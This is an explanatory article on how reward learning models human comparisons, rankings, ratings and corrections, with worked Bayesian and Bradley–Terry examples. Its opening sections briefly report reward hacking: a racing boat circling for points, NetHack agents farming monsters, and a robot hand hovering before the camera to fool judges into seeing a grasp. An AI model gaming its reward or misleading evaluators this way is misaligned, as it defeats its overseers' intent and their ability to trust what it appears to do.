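# Human response models in reward learning: comparisons, rankings, ratings and corrections as noisy evidence of a reward

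## Treating a human answer as evidence about a reward function

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system infers a reward function from people's judgements. A reward function gives each behaviour or piece of text a number for how good it is. People seldom state these numbers directly. They pick one of two video clips, rank three answers, give a summary five points out of seven, or push a robot's arm away from a cup. To infer a reward function from these responses, the system needs a human response model, which gives the probability of each possible response, assuming a particular reward function is the true one.

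The reward function matters because developers use it to train a program (the agent) through reinforcement learning. The agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible, whether or not anyone intended the behaviour that results.

### Why developers learn rewards instead of writing them

Some tasks have no obvious reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how.

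Other tasks have an obvious formula that turns out to be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions their makers did not expect. In one, researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a finished race. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made little progress towards the game's goal.

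Anyone watching that boat could tell that it was not racing. People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot specify, which is the main argument for learning rewards from them. Christiano and colleagues taught simulated agents new behaviours, including a backflip, using about an hour of human feedback. Hand-written rewards are still useful, though. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that starts from a designer's rough reward and corrects it using people's preferences. On benchmark tasks prone to reward hacking, it did substantially better than learning a reward from scratch.

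### What the reward attaches to

In robotics and games, people judge either a trajectory, which is a full sequence of states and actions, or a segment, which is a stretch of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, often with later rewards given less weight. The partial return is the same sum over a segment. Christiano and colleagues showed people segments one to two seconds long, and people typically took three to five seconds to answer.

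Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual simplification for language models, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the reward is one number for the prompt and response together.

### From an answer to a belief

The commonest response model for a choice between two options is the logistic rule. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of options A and B, then

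P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly differences in reward affect the person's answers. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at very large β they almost always pick the option with the higher reward. The exponential form comes from older models of choice in psychology and economics.

Suppose a robot can take route A or route B, and only two reward functions are possible. Under reward 1, A is better than B by 2. Under reward 2, B is better than A by 1. The system starts with the belief, called the prior, that the two reward functions are equally probable, and then a person picks A.

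The likelihood is the probability of that answer under a given reward function. With β = 1, it is 0.881 under reward 1 and 0.269 under reward 2. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. With equal priors, the posterior probability of reward 1, which is its probability after the answer, is 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.269), or 0.77.

| β | Likelihood under reward 1 | Likelihood under reward 2 | Posterior for reward 1 |
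|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.438 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.77 |
| very large | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The person made the same choice in every row. At β = 0.25, one pick of A barely changes the belief, and it takes four consecutive picks to raise it above 0.77. At very large β, a single pick makes the belief nearly certain, which is fine if the person never chooses by mistake but a serious error otherwise.

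Computing a full posterior over reward functions usually takes too much computation when the reward function is a large neural network, so most systems use maximum likelihood, searching for the one reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts. They modified a language model to output a single number for each summary, then trained it so that the logistic rule, applied to the difference between two summaries' numbers, predicted people's choices as well as possible. Maximum likelihood gives a best guess but no measure of its uncertainty. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, keep an approximate posterior instead, so their system also reports where the reward remains uncertain given the answers.

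Even unlimited answers may not single out one reward function. Only the difference r(A) − r(B) enters the logistic rule, so adding 5 to every reward changes no probability. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the best-fitting reward becomes unique once the reward of one reference action is known. The scale floats as well, because β and the reward difference appear only as a product. If a person picks A seven times out of ten, the fitted gap is 0.85 at β = 1 and 3.4 at β = 0.25, and the two fit equally well. (In the route example β made a difference because both candidate rewards came with fixed sizes.)

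A reward function is identifiable if unlimited human answers would determine it, up to differences that do not matter for the intended use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls the remaining ambiguity harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. Adding 5 to every summary's reward is harmless, since the best summary stays the best. But if people compare only segments of equal length, adding 1 to the reward of every step changes none of their answers and gives an agent that can end its task early extra reward for prolonging it.

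### One post, four kinds of answer

Stiennon and colleagues reproduce a post by a young man who wants advice before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. They show three summaries of it. The young man wrote X, which describes him as terrified. Y comes from a model trained only to imitate human summaries, and mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. Z comes from a model trained on human judgements, and mentions the first date, the cycling, his nerves and the request for tips. A reader could respond to these summaries in at least four ways.

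If the reader says that Z is better than X, this is evidence that r(Z) − r(X) is positive, but it is not evidence about r(Y). Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons between summaries.

The reader might rank Z first, Y second and X third. This ranking implies three pairwise preferences, but they come from a single judgement, and the usual ranking model treats them as two choices, first of the best of the three and then of the better of the remaining two.

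A score, such as six out of seven for Z, rates one summary on its own. To use it, the system has to know what this reader means by a six. Baur and colleagues assume that the reader has a noisy inner value for the summary and reports which interval it falls in, and they let the intervals differ in width. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) instead train the reward to match the rating as a number, which assumes that the step from five to six is as large as the step from one to two.

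Finally, the reader might correct X, changing "terrified" to "nervous". At the least, this is evidence that the edited version is better than the original, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) likewise treats corrections as local comparisons. Even this comparison is noisy evidence. When Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries, a separate group of readers preferred the edited version 84.1 percent of the time.

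In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a bolder reading of a correction, as a choice among all the changes the person could have made. Their example is a robot crossing a room with a rug. A person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug. If the person makes no errors, this rules out every reward function on which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal. A correction to the robot's path can also rule out rewards that favour dirtying the rug. This extra information comes entirely from nearby changes that the person was never shown and did not choose, some of which would have grazed the rug.

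### Five assumptions in every response model

Each of these readings rests on assumptions about the person, and there are five that a response model has to make, openly or not.

1. What the options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because the cheaper, larger pack escaped notice. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a taste for flashy packaging and high prices. For comparisons the options are on the screen. The dispute is over corrections and interventions, where the system has to guess them.

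2. What quantity the person judges. Christiano and colleagues assumed that it was the sum of reward over the clip. A rival view holds that people judge the decisions in a clip, or the prospects at its end. People can also judge only what they see: in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it looked to the human judges as if it had grasped it.

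3. How error enters. Under the logistic rule, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the reward gap grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, whatever the gap. That caps the probability of a correct pick at 0.95, and in the route example it lowers the posterior from 0.77 to 0.74. The later argument here is about whether one error rate can serve for all people, questions and kinds of feedback.

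4. Whether answers are independent given the reward. Baur and colleagues state this assumption outright, and it is what allows them to multiply likelihoods. Two independent picks of route A raise the posterior for reward 1 to 0.91. If the second pick only repeats the first from memory, the posterior should stay at 0.77. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list fatigue, boredom and anchoring on earlier examples among the ways in which one question affects the answer to the next. These effects come up both in the argument about reliability and in the one about stable preferences.

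5. Whether one reward lies behind all the answers. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research in which people construct their preferences while answering, so that the form of the question shapes the result. Different people may also want different things, and this is hard to tell apart from error. The researchers in the summary project agreed with each other on 73 percent of comparisons. Assume for simplicity that all the pairs were equally hard. Then 73 percent is what one would see if everybody shared a single reward and picked the better summary 84 percent of the time. It is also what one would see if nobody ever slipped and people split 84 to 16 in their tastes. Whether a single stable reward exists at all is the deepest of the disputes.

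When an assumption fails, the response model is misspecified, meaning it does not match how people really answer, and more data may not help. Suppose reward 1 is true in the route example, but the person is very unreliable, with β = 0.1, and so picks A only 55 times in 100. After those 100 choices, a system with the correct β favours reward 1 by about three to one. A system that assumes β = 1 predicts 88 picks of A under reward 1 and 27 under reward 2, so it favours reward 2 by more than ten million to one. The error is this large partly because there are only two candidate rewards. If the second system could fit any gap in reward between the routes, it would correctly find A better than B, but it would estimate the gap as 0.2 instead of 2.

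## The view that every kind of feedback is a noisy choice

Jeon and colleagues argue that a person who gives a robot feedback is picking one option from a set, and tends to pick options that lead to high-reward behaviour. They call this reward-rational choice, and apply it to comparisons, corrections, instructions and even the state in which people leave a room. On this view, pressing a robot's off switch or telling it to keep out of the water is implicitly a comparison between trajectories.

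### The formula and its two ingredients

To apply the view to a new kind of feedback, a designer specifies two things. The choice set C contains everything the person could have done, including options that nobody displayed. The grounding function ψ maps each option to robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a button press. The probability that the person picks option c* is then

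P(c* | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ψ(c*))]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ψ(c))])

where the sum runs over every option c in C. E is an average, which matters when an option stands for several possible trajectories. With two options that stand for one trajectory each, the formula reduces to the logistic rule.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two trajectories on the screen | itself |
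| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have shown | itself |
| Off switch | press, or do nothing | stopping here; carrying on |
| Instruction | every instruction that suits the setting | a random trajectory that obeys it |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | what the robot did; what the person expected |
| Designer's rough reward | every reward the designer could have written | the behaviour it produces in training |
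| State of a room | every state the room could be in | human behaviour that would have led to it |

For example, a robot is about to cross a rug on its way to a goal when its owner presses the off switch. Doing nothing would have stood for the trajectory the robot was going to follow. Pressing stands for the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still until time runs out. Here, standing still has a return of 0, and finishing the trip has a return of −4 if the rug matters and +3 if it does not. With β = 1, the owner presses with probability 0.98 if the rug matters and 0.05 if it does not. Starting from equal priors, the robot should now be 95 percent sure that the rug matters, and it can apply this to other rugs.

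Spoken instructions show better why the choice set matters. A robot can obey "Do not go into the water" by walking around the water to the goal or by not moving at all. Suppose these are the only two trajectories that obey the instruction, and the person's only alternative was to say "Stay where you are". Under reward 1, walking around is worth 4 and staying put is worth 0. Under reward 2, these values are swapped. The average reward of obeying the water instruction is 2 in both cases, so this average alone does not favour either reward. But "Stay where you are" is worth 0 under reward 1 and 4 under reward 2. With β = 1, the probability that the person gives the water instruction is 0.88 under reward 1 and 0.12 under reward 2. The robot should conclude that it ought to move, because a person who wanted it to stay would probably have said so.

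Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues note that their formula for language is equivalent to a standard model of such reasoning, the rational speech acts model. Treating all obedient trajectories as equally likely is a simplification. A reviewer of their paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS observed that an instruction such as "prefer to avoid water" would favour some trajectories over others. The formula allows for this, since ψ can map an instruction to any distribution over trajectories, but someone has to work out the right distribution for each instruction.

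The system has to guess implicit choice sets, but they let a person giving a demonstration search through far more options than any designer could put on a screen.

### Where the exponential comes from

There are three standard arguments for the exponential form, and they make different assumptions about people.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer, a condition called independence from irrelevant alternatives. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, they should still do so when juice is added to the menu. If every option also has some chance of being picked, we can use any option as a reference and define v(a) as the odds of picking a over it. Since these odds are the same in every choice set, the probability of picking a must be v(a) divided by the sum of v over the set.

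This rule contains no exponential until we also assume that v is an exponential function of reward, a step that Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) spell out in *LESS is More*. The assumption is reasonable if only differences in reward should matter, because the exponential is the only continuous form with that property.

Luce's axiom requires choices to be consistent but does not explain mistakes. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) proved that the axiom holds exactly when people pick only options that are best under some preference and break ties at random in a consistent way. On this account, if every option has some chance of being picked, all of them are tied for best. This is awkward for reward learning, which treats low-probability choices as errors.

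The second argument comes from economics and does describe errors. The person always picks the option that seems best, but perceives its value with noise. Let the perceived value of option i be β × r(i) plus a noise term. The noise terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Option i wins with perceived value x if it has that value and all the others fall below it. Write S for the sum of exp(β × r(j)) over all options j. Multiplying the probabilities gives a density of

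exp(β × r(i)) × exp(−x) × exp(−S × exp(−x))

and integrating over x gives exp(β × r(i)) / S, which is the exponential rule. Economists call it the multinomial logit model, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, treat the two names as equivalent.

On this argument, β determines the size of the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β in units of reward. The doubtful assumption is that the noise is independent across options, since someone who overrates one path to the left of an obstacle will probably overrate a nearly identical path too.

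Jeon and colleagues give a third argument, which assumes the modeller knows only that the person's average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the modeller then chooses the most spread-out distribution over choices that has this average. In that distribution, the logarithm of each probability is a linear function of reward with slope β, so the probabilities are exponential in reward. Each ε corresponds to one β. With two options whose rewards differ by 2, a shortfall of 0.24 gives β = 1, a shortfall of 0.76 gives β = 0.25, and a shortfall of 1 gives β = 0, which is random choice. A shortfall above 1 makes β negative, meaning that the person favours the worse option.

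They present this as a model of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough, and conclude that satisficing and the exponential rule are equivalent. That is true only if "good enough" describes the average reward of the person's choices. Someone who accepted only options above a threshold would never pick a terrible one, whereas the exponential rule gives every option some probability.

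None of the three arguments is evidence about how people behave. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how well the formula fits human choices, since the whole framework depends on it. The published paper contains no test of that fit.

### Pooling different kinds of feedback

The main practical benefit of a single formula is that a system can combine different kinds of feedback. If it assumes the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, it can multiply their likelihoods, each with its own choice set, grounding and β. For example, a robot could receive demonstrations during training, then corrections and a press of the off switch during use, and use all three to update a single belief about the reward.

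Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. They began with 1,371 possible weightings of these three aims. A hand-written reward that worked in two training settings eliminated many weightings, but some that remained produced bad motions in two new settings. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining weighting produced the right motion in all four settings. The case study treats all the feedback as free of error, so it illustrates the pooling but does not test the noise model.

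Different kinds of feedback can also be pooled without the choice formula, as long as each kind has some likelihood. Baur and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. On benchmark tasks, rewards learned jointly did better than rewards learned from a single type of feedback. Only comparisons and demonstrations follow the exponential rule in their system. They model a stop as an event that becomes more probable as the robot's poor decisions accumulate.

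The formula is also hard to compute for demonstrations, because its denominator sums over every trajectory the person could have shown. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, add that a single choice cannot express a ranking, or the information that a demonstration shows what to avoid. Their method, LEOPARD, uses partial orderings, which rank some trajectories above others and leave the rest unranked. It treats each trajectory as a noisy choice from a set containing itself and everything ranked below it. Good demonstrations rank above whatever the agent does and failed ones below it, so the sums cover only recorded trajectories. LEOPARD keeps the exponential rule but drops the assumption that each piece of feedback is one choice from a complete set of alternatives. With limited simulated feedback, it outperformed the usual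 procedure of learning from demonstrations first and then fine-tuning on comparisons.

### Asking for the most informative kind

The formula gives the probability of every possible answer, so a system can work out in advance how much it expects to learn from a question. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty about the reward. One bit settles which of two equally probable rewards is true. With β = 1, asking for a comparison of routes A and B in the earlier example has an expected gain of 0.30 bits. Letting the owner decide whether to stop the robot at the rug has an expected gain of 0.80 bits, because the two candidate rewards differ more sharply there.

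The effort that a kind of feedback requires matters as well as the information it provides. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that flying a helicopter is much harder than judging somebody else's flight, and that the framework did not account for such differences. Jeon and colleagues reply in the published version that they are easy to add. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) does this by subtracting a penalty for each question from its expected gain. The robot should stop asking once every question's penalty exceeds its expected gain. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, also account for the chance that the person will not respond in the requested format. Their system, tested in simulation, first picks the critical situations to ask about and then the format.

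Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons on eight simulated grids, four for learning and four for testing. The reward depended on the colours of the squares, and the simulated person never made a mistake. At each of ten steps, the system picked the question that would leave the fewest rewards still possible. Demonstrations were better at first, when the system knew little, and comparisons were better later, for refining the estimate. Using both led to lower regret (the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward) on the test grids than demonstrations alone, and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. The selection rule slightly favoured demonstrations, since it scored them by their average answer and comparisons by their worst-case one, but the curves for each type used alone show the same pattern.

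*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* evaluates demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops by the share of possible rewards that remain consistent with the feedback. The feedback comes from a simulated teacher that knows the true reward and makes no errors. On a small grid, demonstrations left the smallest share for every number of questions from one to twenty. Comparisons came close only with fifteen or more questions, while corrections and stops levelled off at much larger shares than either.

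The study proves that, outside degenerate cases, unlimited comparisons leave strictly fewer possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or stops. Comparisons can show which of two bad trajectories is worse, whereas a demonstration implies only that the chosen trajectory beats every alternative from the same starting point.

This ordering depends on good questions. In a grid world with lava, where the teacher picked its feedback at random, stops led to lower regret than comparisons because they tended to occur just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. A method that selected both the grids and the questions brought regret on unseen grids to zero or nearly zero for every type of feedback. Demonstrations may not keep their early advantage with real people, because giving a good demonstration can be much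 harder than making a comparison.

### The choice of feedback type as evidence

If a person can either correct a robot or switch it off, their choice between the two is itself evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and model it with the same formula they use for choices within a type of feedback. The person first picks a type of feedback with rationality β₀, according to the behaviour it is likely to produce, and then picks an option within that type.

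In one simulation, a robot heads for a goal on a grid with lava, and a person can either correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction would still take the robot through lava, the person's best option is to switch it off, and a learner that accounts for the choice between feedback types (the meta-choice) becomes more confident that lava is bad. When a good correction exists and the person gives it, the same learner becomes more confident that reaching the goal matters, since the person could have switched the robot off. In both cases, it had lower regret than a learner that ignored the options in the feedback type the person didn't use.

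The simulated people made their meta-choices by the same formula that the learner assumed, which favours the method. When the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, assuming a deliberate meta-choice led to large errors. A real person might reach for the off switch because it is closer, so this inference is only as reliable as the evidence that people weigh the alternatives.

### Six kinds of feedback compared

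Metz and colleagues ran a broader comparison, in ten simulated environments that included walking robots and motorway driving. They generated six types of feedback from the environments' true rewards and from trained expert agents:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- pairwise comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions
- preferences between two such descriptions

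For each type of feedback, they collected 10,000 items, trained a reward model, and then trained a new agent on that reward. They repeated this with five separate datasets.

No type of feedback was best in every environment. Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. In several environments, other types matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice. When the researchers added noise, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than rewards learned from descriptions did. Descriptions did well partly because the feedback was simulated. Each description reported the average true reward of a group of situations, which people would find hard to supply, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting such feedback is a challenge.

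A reward's correlation with the true reward was also a poor guide to the resulting behaviour. For a humanoid robot, some rewards with low correlation produced agents nearly as good as the expert, while for a four-legged robot, rewards with high correlation produced disappointing agents.

Metz and colleagues got mixed results from combining all six types. An average of the six reward models matched the best single type for one running robot, but did no better than the average single type for a walking robot. In a preliminary experiment, leaving out corrections improved most combinations. These results are not evidence against multiplying likelihoods, because the six models were trained separately and their outputs averaged. The models for ratings and descriptions also did not use the choice formula. The results support using other feedback besides comparisons, but they do not show that every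 kind of feedback is a noisy choice.

### The duplicate-option objection

The best-known objection to the exponential rule is that adding a copy of one option lowers the probability of the others. If two options are equally good, the rule gives each a probability of 1/2. If an exact copy of the second is added, the rule gives each of the three 1/3. The first option loses a third of its probability, although it has not changed and the person has no new alternative worth considering. Independence from irrelevant alternatives implies this result, and in the noise argument it follows from giving the copy its own independent error.

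Comparisons avoid this problem because their choice set contains only the two options on the screen. The problem matters when the choice set is implicit. In the water example, suppose the designer lists ten ways of saying "Do not go into the water" and still only one way of saying "Stay where you are". The paraphrases alone lower the posterior for reward 1 from 0.88 to 0.63. The problem is worse for trajectories, since any path has countless near-copies, and some paths have more than others.

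Bobu and colleagues answer with a modified rule, LESS, which divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the amount of similar trajectories around it:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward) / (total similarity to all trajectories)

Similarity depends on features such as distance from an obstacle. An option and its exact copy each get half weight, so the three probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If no two options are alike, the rule reduces to the ordinary exponential one.

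They tested this online with 80 people and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle and two equally short paths around it, one on each side, and 47.5 percent chose the left. Another group saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right, similar to the one already there. From the first group's choices, the exponential rule predicts that 23 percent of the second group will go left, and LESS predicts 47.5 percent. The actual figure was 41 percent.

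The result differs significantly from the exponential prediction and is compatible with LESS. But the second group had only 37 people, so the figure has a standard error of about 8 points, and the extra paths may still have had a modest effect. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither rule predicted. The study is good evidence that near-copies do not count as full alternatives, but much weaker evidence for the specific discount LESS uses.

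The choice of rule affects what a robot learns. Under the exponential rule, a demonstration is weak evidence if it has many similar alternatives, because these inflate the denominator, and strong evidence if it is unusual. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Because no computer can sum over all trajectories, the system used random samples, and the researchers checked how much its conclusions varied from sample to sample. In a task about keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions from a single demonstration than the exponential rule did with samples of up to 100 trajectories, and the two rules did not differ with 300 or more. When the system learned from all twelve people's demonstrations at once, the exponential rule gave more consistent conclusions. The researchers could not tell which rule was more accurate, because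 they did not know the participants' true rewards.

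## Comparisons and rankings as noisy choices

With comparisons, the designer has to guess only how often the person picks the worse option, not the choice set or the grounding function. Psychologists and statisticians worked on this problem for decades before anyone trained a reward model, and current systems still use their formulas.

### From Thurstone to Bradley and Terry

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the quality of handwriting. In 1927 he proposed that each item makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, and that a person comparing two items reports the stronger impression. Suppose the impressions of A and B follow normal distributions with means r(A) and r(B), standard deviations s(A) and s(B), and correlation ρ. Then

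P(person picks A) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ × s(A) × s(B)) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Most applications assume that the impressions are independent and equally noisy, which reduces the denominator to s√2. Statisticians call the result a probit model.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. Each item has a positive strength, and A beats B with probability

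P(person picks A) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B))

Writing each strength as exp(β × r) gives the logistic rule. Thurstone's model gives the same rule if its normal noise is replaced with Gumbel noise, because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic curve. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, or a reward gap of about 2.3 at β = 1.

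The table gives the probability of picking the worse option under each curve. The normal curve has the width that brings it closest to the logistic curve.

| Reward gap (β = 1) | Logistic | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.02% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.0001% |

The curves never differ by more than one percentage point, but at large gaps their error rates differ by a large factor. At a gap of 8, the logistic rule predicts one wrong pick in about 3,000 comparisons, and the normal rule predicts one in about 770,000.

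Either curve can match any choice frequency for a single pair with a suitable gap, so a test between them needs at least three items. If A beats B 88 percent of the time and B beats C 88 percent of the time, the logistic rule predicts that A beats C 98.2 percent of the time, and the normal rule predicts 99.1 percent. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than a thousand comparisons of A with C. The choice between the curves is therefore mostly one of convenience, and the logistic rule is simpler to compute.

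### The missing zero point and the missing scale

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so developers have to choose which reward counts as zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained on human feedback. The developers shifted the learned reward so that answers written by their labellers scored 0 on average.

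For language models, comparisons usually leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, because people normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a cooking question and subtracting 3 from the reward of every answer to a tax question would not change any predicted choice. The comparisons therefore don't show whether a good cooking answer is better than a good tax answer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that their analysis extends to comparisons across prompts, which would determine the differences between these constants. In general, two groups of items share a zero point only if some chain of comparisons connects them.

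The missing constants don't matter when the reward is only used to choose among answers to one prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that the reward implied by DPO includes a term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt.

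In robot tasks, a constant added to the reward at every step matters if the agent can end the task early. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings because the moment of ending would have leaked information about the goal, and this also made the constant harmless.

Comparisons also leave the scale of the reward undetermined, which can affect what a language model learns. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength λ, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If people pick one answer seven times out of ten, the gap could be 0.85 or 3.4, depending on the assumed β. With λ = 1, the smaller gap multiplies the odds by 2.3 and the larger one by 30, so developers have to take the scale of the reward into account when they set λ.

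Because choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, they don't determine the reward's zero point. Raheja and Pochhi write that this dependence makes the reward "scale-free", but once a developer fixes β at 1, the scale follows from how often people pick each option. The exception is when people never disagree. If A wins ten times out of ten, a larger gap always fits better, so no finite gap is the best fit. Identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO in Raheja and Pochhi's survey, deals with this by aiming for a fixed gap.

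### How consistent the answers should be

Both models also require the choice probabilities for different pairs to satisfy forms of stochastic transitivity. This is a version of "if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C" that allows for error.

- **Weak:** if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.
- **Strong:** under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.
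- **Linear:** each item has a number, and the probability that one item beats another is an increasing function of the difference between their numbers.

The linear form implies the strong form, which implies the weak one. Bradley–Terry and the equal-noise version of Thurstone's model are both linear. In Bradley–Terry, the odds also multiply, so if A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1.

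Strong stochastic transitivity is a demanding assumption. Suppose readers compare three summaries: one with a typo, the same summary with the typo corrected, and an unrelated summary of about the same quality. Nearly everyone will prefer the corrected version to the one with the typo. But if readers split evenly between the unrelated summary and the one with the typo, they will probably split almost evenly between the unrelated summary and the corrected version too. Strong transitivity would require nearly everyone to prefer the corrected version to the unrelated summary as well. Thurstone's general formula implies only weak transitivity. It can fit this pattern because the impressions of two nearly identical summaries are highly correlated, so the noise mostly cancels when a reader compares them.

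These conditions apply to probabilities, and single answers can break them by chance. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. A person who answers the three comparisons independently will produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, about 13 percent of the time, so one cycle is no evidence against the model. If each pair were compared many times, and A beat B, B beat C and C beat A 60 percent of the time, that would be evidence against it, because the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three items the same reward and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Whether real answers contain such cycles is a separate question about the stability of preferences.

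### Rankings as repeated choices

The usual model for rankings bears the names of Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett, who published it in 1975. The person makes a noisy-rational choice of the best item, sets it aside, chooses the best of the rest, and continues until one item is left. The probability of a ranking is the product of these choice probabilities. For three items,

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B)) + exp(β × r(C))] × exp(β × r(B)) / [exp(β × r(B)) + exp(β × r(C))]

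With two items, this ranking model is the Bradley–Terry model. If items A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1, the person picks A first with probability 0.665 and then picks B over C with probability 0.731, so the correct ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

We could instead treat the ranking as three separate comparisons and multiply their probabilities, which gives 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471. The next table compares the two methods for every outcome.

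| Outcome | Plackett–Luce | Product of three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| A cycle | 0 | 0.127 |

These are different models. The product gives about 13 percent of its probability to cycles, which cannot occur in a ranking. Removing the cycles and rescaling raises the probability of the correct ranking from 0.486 to 0.540.

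The probability of a ranking also depends on the order in which people build it. In the Plackett–Luce model, people rank from the top down, so they are more likely to swap the best two items than the worst two (0.216 against 0.179). If they instead start by eliminating the worst item, using the same kind of rule, the two probabilities are reversed. A developer who fits the model therefore assumes something about how people rank as well as about the reward.

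### Splitting rankings into pairs

Developers of language models have often split rankings into pairs. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, because this was faster than collecting comparisons one at a time. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

These pairs are not independent. Suppose the person forms one noisy impression of each answer and sorts the answers by those impressions. With Gumbel noise, this is equivalent to the Plackett–Luce model. Someone who overrates A is then more likely to favour it in every pair that contains it. If A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, A ranks above C with probability 0.91 when it also ranks above B, but only 0.80 when it ranks below B.

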